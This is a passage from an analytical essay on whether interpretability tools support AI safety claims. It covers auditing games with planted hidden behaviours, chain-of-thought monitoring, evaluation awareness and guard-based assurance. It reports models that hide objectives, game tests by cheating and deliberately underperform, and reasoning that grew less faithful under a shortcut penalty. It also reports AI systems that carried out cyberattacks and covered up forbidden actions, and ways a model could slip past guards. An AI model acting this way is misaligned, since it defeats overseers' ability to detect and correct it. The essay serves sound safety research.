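The formulas suggest one reason. Substituting the autoencoder's version of a into the probe's score gives

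w·a = x₁(w·d₁) + x₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e.

A linear probe on the activations can use all of these terms. A probe on the features alone loses w·e, and if it is limited to a few features, it loses most of the other terms too. The autoencoder's features therefore have to match the concept of harmful intent well enough to make up for the lost information.

Other comparisons supported the same conclusion. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering a model's outputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports occasional improvements on individual datasets but no consistent gain. The researchers had hoped that autoencoders would be good at revealing spurious correlations, a defect that saliency maps often missed, but simpler methods gave similar results.

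There are two main objections to these comparisons. In *rakuten sae probes for pii detection*, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that earlier tests mostly used clean, well-labelled data that closely resembled the training data, and so may have undervalued autoencoders. This is a fair criticism of some tests, but less so of DeepMind's, which used new jailbreaks. The better objection is in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which concedes that the results matter little to someone who only wants autoencoders to discover unknown features. Harmful intent is a known problem with plenty of labelled examples, so a probe should detect it well.

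DeepMind's team nevertheless gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how by December 2025 the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems where it could measure progress directly. The evidence favours a probe for a defect that a developer can already describe, but an unknown defect needs a different kind of test.

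### The auditing game of 2025

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden defect, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a well-known game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to please its reward model, the network that scores its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

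Sparse autoencoders contributed to this success. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out knowledge it was trained to conceal as an assistant. This technique requires control over the prompt format but no access to the model's activations.

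The game showed that skilled people can find a hidden objective in a language model, but not how often they would succeed. Even if the four teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The organisers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer. In a different game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

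### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models in total.

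The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
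| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder training against admitting it. The tools made almost no difference when the researchers had planted the behaviour with example conversations instead, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against admitting it.

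Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped with one of the models that gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when a user raised specific legislation. Using chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the text-only techniques.

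In another behaviour, the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent detect this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different laboratories, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

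### Good tools that don't help the auditor

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

The first problem was that the agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper model fixed this by generating varied inputs automatically.

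Some tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones. When the agent read summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own as when it had only chat.

The third was a failure to interpret good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, much as some clinicians had missed what their heat maps implied.

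The gap may narrow with better agents, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026. But a developer who wants credit for an interpretability tool should measure what the auditor finds with and without it, not just score the tool on its own.

Even the best success rate would give a safety case only modest support. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and can check all ten of the agent's guesses and dismiss the wrong ones. If an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing, that chance falls to 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate an audit that finds nothing would lower the chance only to 8%.

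The real value could be even lower, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent faces no penalty for wrong guesses. A developer would also need to know how often auditors raise false alarms about sound models, and how much work it takes to dismiss one.

### Why planted defects may be easier to find

Planting defects in a model lets researchers count how many a tool misses. A tool that can't find a strong, planted behaviour probably won't find a subtler one that arose by accident. When a tool succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the tool may have detected traces of the planting.

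Szablewski and colleagues tested this possibility with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, adjusting the training so that all seven versions showed the quirk about equally often. A tool that detected the quirk itself should have done about equally well on all seven.

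For most combinations of tool and quirk, the quirk was much easier to find in some versions of the model than in others. The most realistic method of adding a quirk altered part of the model's original training data, as though the quirk had been there from the start, and often produced models that were harder to read. Quirks were usually much harder still to find when a new model had learned them by training on a quirky model's conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

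These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the success rate on one set of planted defects evidently depends as much on the planting method as on the tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes choosing training methods by several measures of realism. In medical models, these measures correlate with how easily auditors find the planted behaviour. The paper warns that the measures are only proxies, and that developers could optimise for them without making the models more realistic.

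### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied language models without planting defects in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour. The agent then tried different edits to the prompt to find out what caused the behaviour.

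In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

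Thousands of such experiments gave the team known answers about behaviour that nobody had planned. The team then showed a second agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some agents worked from these alone, while others could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

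None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held for two target models and when agents from three companies made the predictions, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this result.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Rudin had made a similar complaint about saliency maps.

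This also helps explain why planted defects are easier to find. Researchers can train a model to keep a word secret, and an auditor can then look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum example, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and the auditor needed to learn that they had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the experiment, which is that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. A full investigation costs only a dollar or two. Interpretability tools matter most for questions that can't be tested this way, such as whether a model behaved well because the situation looked like a test. The tools might do better on those questions, but nobody can check their answers there, so failure on checkable questions is a bad sign. The team also excluded tools that change activations,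 because using them comes close to running the experiment itself.

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the tools are for suggesting causes, which developers then test in other ways. This was also the best defence of feature attributions. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. A developer with several plausible guesses may still want the tool's hint about which to test first, but these cases don't show it finding anything a good guesser would have missed.

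### Written reasoning as a model's explanation of itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the model's own explanation, and anyone can read it without special tools. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes it as a boon for safety researchers, but the chain of thought does not always reveal the model's actual reasoning.

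A model's reasoning is very useful for detecting misbehavior when it is informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's reasoning during programming tasks to detect reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

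Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should include the hint. Planted hints have the same weakness as planted defects. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only two on a more general set. Their own search for unexpected behaviour also found unfaithful reasoning that nobody had tried to provoke.

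Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that language models know something about their own decisions that an observer doesn't, as a person might. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Larger models may differ, but for now an auditor has no good reason to give a model's account of itself more weight than an observer's.

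Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's reasoning as well as its solutions. Google's post on the subject is Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

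| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions showed that the penalty was not working, but someone who read only the reasoning would have thought it was, because open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. If the 26% rise roughly tracks the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall therefore greatly exaggerates the change in behaviour.

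This run was small and wasn't part of developing a product. In a similar run, after Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run. At the end of that first run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor that read the reasoning would therefore still have been useful, but it would have become much less reliable without any obvious sign in the text.

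Reasoning may also become less informative without such an accident. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey sees both findings as a reason to monitor activations directly. Training runs like Google's would be a good place to test such monitors, because nobody planted the unmentioned shortcuts for auditors to find, and researchers can identify them from the solutions and count how many a monitor catches.

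## Safety claims that cite interpretability

AI companies also cite interpretability when they publicly argue that a new model is safe enough to use. A tool can help researchers but still be too weak to support the conclusions a company draws from it, so the published claims need to be checked separately from the tools.

### From brain scans to production monitors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for relying on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He notes that developers train language models without designing their mechanisms, so they struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They can test for it, but Amodei considers behavioural tests an unreliable way to detect deceit, much like asking people whether they are terrorists. He proposes a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including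 tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment.

In the essay, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bet that it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. It is too early to say that either date has been missed. Amodei also worried that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready.

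In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team described a change of direction. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now focuses more on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better. Monitors that Anthropic runs in production now build on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

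Difficulty was one reason for the change. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were computing at the time. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, so two leading groups now put less effort into fully explaining a model, which would be the closest thing to a brain scan.

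### Four claims and the evidence they need

Interpretability can support at least four kinds of claim about a model. They sound similar but need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We found a problem" | Confirmation by a second method, such as a test that reproduces the behaviour |
| "We looked and found none" | The share of such problems that the method catches, measured on models known to have them |
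| "This mechanism causes this behaviour" | Experiments in which changing the mechanism changes the behaviour as predicted |
| "The model has no such mechanism" | A complete account of what the network computes on the relevant inputs, or a proof |

The easiest safety claim to support is that a tool helped find a problem, because the tool only has to point investigators towards something they can confirm in another way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool starts with two copies of the model. One learns to turn activations into a text description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

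In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. Once another method has confirmed a finding, errors in the tool's other descriptions matter little.

To support a causal claim about a network, researchers have to intervene in it. Amodei recalls an experiment in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge. To show that Claude normally depends on the feature to do so, the researchers would also have to suppress it and check whether Claude stopped mentioning the bridge when the subject came up.

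Amodei's other example is a chain of features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". If this account is right, replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento, while an equally large change in a random direction should not. Even if both predictions hold, the result covers only that question and others like it, since the model may reach the same answer in a different way on other prompts.

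It is far harder to show that a model has no mechanism for, say, deceiving its developers. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, a search of the known features would cover at most about 3% of the total. Even a full list of features wouldn't be enough to rule out a harmful mechanism, because it could combine features that all look harmless.

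### What an all-clear is worth

In most safety arguments, a search that finds no defect has to make the defect reasonably unlikely, but it doesn't have to prove the defect absent. How unlikely the defect becomes depends mainly on the share of defects the search method catches.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden defect. A method that catches 90% of defects misses ten of those models. If it also raises false alarms about 5% of the 900 sound models, it clears 855 of them. In total it clears 865 models, and ten of those, or about 1.2%, have the defect. In general, if p is the chance of a defect before the search, c the share of defects caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

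chance of a defect after an all-clear = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Here are the results for other catch rates, with the same 10% starting chance and 5% false alarms:

| Share of defects caught | Chance of a defect after an all-clear |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9.5% |

A method might well catch 90% of familiar defects and only 30% of unfamiliar ones. A developer who measured the first figure and used it for every kind of defect would understate the remaining risk from unfamiliar ones by a factor of more than six. A tool that caught 60% of defects, as in the 60% row, would literally meet the goal of detecting "most model problems". It would have to catch about 99.1% to reduce the remaining chance of a defect to one in a thousand.

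The false-alarm rate has little effect on how reliable an all-clear is. If the rate rose from 5% to 20%, the figure in the top row would rise only to 1.4%. False alarms matter more for the developer's workload and for how seriously people take the next alarm.

Reviewers who agree about the tool's accuracy may still disagree about the starting chance that a model has a defect. If that chance is 50%, it falls to about 9.5% when the method that catches 90% of defects finds nothing. The disagreement is about how often training produces such defects, and a search of a model's internals can't settle that.

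Establishing the catch rate also takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a method catches at least 90% of defects needs it to catch about 30 in a row. Those defects also have to resemble ones that might arise by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Claude Mythos Preview, describes four exercises of this kind to date. In the latest, the company trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only once it had been through several sessions that shared the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which covers far more than interpretability, didn't detect the model.

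Anthropic had chosen this behaviour because it is hard to detect, so one miss doesn't mean the audit misses most defects. The company also argues that a model with this defect would do no harm at present, because its staff don't use models in ways that would trigger the behaviour. That is reasonable, but it would stop being true if staff adopted a tool that shared memory between sessions. Similarly, Waymo's record on city streets was little help in assessing its cars once they entered freeways.

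### How risk reports use internal evidence

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed arguments about the risk that its models will cause serious harm on their own initiative, so readers can see what the interpretability results contribute. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers sabotage risk, meaning the risk that the model would act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two of its claims are that an assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistent goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Anthropic supports the second claim with several kinds of evidence, including "exploratory interpretability investigations", the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and tests of its ability to carry out sabotage.

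The evaluation group METR reviewed the report with access to its unpublished parts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but marks the claim that the model couldn't have hidden them as "uncertain". The lack of evidence is reassuring only if that second claim is true. METR's reviewers thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests, and they knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

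METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Some of its confidence therefore came from this operating record rather than the audit.

The April update on Mythos Preview also relies only modestly on internal evidence. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its earlier models had dangerous goals, mainly because they showed no warning signs in heavy use, and adds that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, none of which is specifically about what researchers found inside a model. The claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review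 of the actual training, and the alignment assessment.

The August report also discusses a rise in the company's estimate of the risk, from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the rise to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company thus changed its rating in response to behaviour, as would happen in aviation or with driverless cars.

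Without the interpretability results, the arguments in these Anthropic reports would be somewhat weaker, but the main conclusions would probably stand. That is to the company's credit, since the results can't yet support strong conclusions. It also means that including interpretability results in a system card doesn't indicate that someone has looked inside the model and established that it is safe.

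### When a model suspects a test

The strongest reason to keep working on interpretability is that behavioural tests are becoming less trustworthy. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a defective model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, testers can't tell it from a sound one. Suppose this lowers the share of defects that a test catches from 90% to 10%. If a model had a 10% chance of being defective before the test, passing it lowers that chance only to about 9%, and repeating the test thousands of times won't help if the model suspects it every time.

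A model can notice that a situation looks artificial and act no differently, as Anthropic asks Claude to do, so the 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. Anthropic's own audit includes a measure closer to what a reviewer needs. One AI model examined each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and another scored how much awareness of being tested had affected Mythos 5.2's actions. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that this awareness had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

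cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how those choices changed. If Mythos 5.2 became more cautious when it suspected a test, the audit made it look safer than it is. If it played along with what looked like a harmless exercise, the audit may have made it look worse. The 43% is also an AI model's reading of another model's internals, and it has an error rate that nobody has published.

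Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing the model's internals. In the work on Mythos Preview, they suppressed activity associated with this awareness and ran the behavioural tests again. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

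This experiment probes how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test, which ordinary testing can't do. It is the best use of internal evidence in these reports, but it works only if the researchers suppressed all of the right activity. If some awareness remained, a deceptive model could have kept behaving well, and the small effect on deception would be falsely reassuring. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves badly only when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic also didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

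Anthropic therefore relies mainly on records of how its own staff use a model, which it treats as free of this problem because the work is real. But ordinary work contains few of the strange or extreme situations that tests are designed to create. A model could also behave well for months while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, though Anthropic thinks its models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to do this without slipping up earlier.

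Internal evidence may not stay available either. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere to examine five sources of information about a model, including its behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. This strengthens the case for interpretability research but gives little reason to assume that it will succeed.

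### Assurance in the surrounding system

Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the older discipline of dependable computing, instead recommend trusting the AI as little as possible. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they point out that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of any critical component, which they consider infeasible for AI. They would guard the AI with several layers of simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered and thoroughly assured. The monitored aircraft with a verified fallback follows the same principle.

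Anthropic's own analysis shows why this is attractive. For a model to cause harm, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed, so

risk = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that the attempt succeeds).

Interpretability mostly affects the chance that a model attempts harm, while guards affect the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an audit has left a 7.6% chance that a model has a defect, and that a defective model will make one harmful attempt. A guard that stops 95% of such attempts would cut the risk of harm to about 0.4%. Without a guard, improving the audit until it caught 90% of defects would cut the risk only to 1.2%. A guard's effectiveness is also easier to measure than an audit's, because engineers can stage attacks and count how many the guard stops.

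The calculation overstates how much protection a guard provides, because a model that can keep trying will eventually get past a guard that stops 95% of attempts unless someone responds to the attempts it catches. A capable model may also wait to try something the guard is likely to miss.

A more basic difficulty is that a guard has to recognise harm. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for a driverless car usually needs AI to perceive the road, and that this AI then needs assurance too. They include explanations among the ways to reduce the trust placed in such components, so their position allows some role for examining how the AI works internally.

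Language models create a similar difficulty. A sandbox that blocks network access can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. But no simple program can tell whether a change to a large codebase contains a well-disguised flaw, so the guard is often another language model. Mythos Preview also had enough access inside Anthropic to attempt most of the harmful actions the company considered, so Anthropic says it can't rely on limited access alone to rule any of them out.

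Evidence about a model's abilities also has weaknesses. METR objected that Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on Opus 4.6's autonomous abilities was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. A safety case that relies on guards still has to show that the model can't defeat them, which gets harder as models improve. But the dependability view seems right about priorities for now. A developer can add and test a guard this year without waiting for anyone to understand the model, and can use interpretability in one layer of the defence without depending on it.

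### Compact proofs

Some researchers try to use interpretability to produce a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an account of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. They tried this on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

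The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list and count the right answers. With 64 possible numbers and four places, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose researchers find that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and then copies it. Instead of checking every list, they might check every combination of the largest number, one rival and the number in the last place, which is at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations.

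The proof must also account for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the mechanism gives the right answer a lead of at least five points on 97% of lists, and the rest of the network can reduce that lead by at most four. The network must then be right on at least 97% of lists. If the rest could reduce the lead by six points, the proof would guarantee nothing for lists where the lead is only five, even if the network answers them all correctly.

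Using an explanation to prove a guarantee has an advantage over other uses of interpretability, because nobody has to trust the explanation. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee or none, never a false one. The strength of the guarantee therefore also measures how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. They found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network.

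The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Many small unexplained parts with no apparent pattern can add up, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of each. Most of them may cancel out in a real network, but this can't be used in a proof unless someone can explain why it happens.

The method has so far worked on very small networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so a proof would need a far greater speedup over checking them all. The researchers also had an exact definition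 of a right answer, but nobody has an exact definition of what it means for a model not to deceive us.
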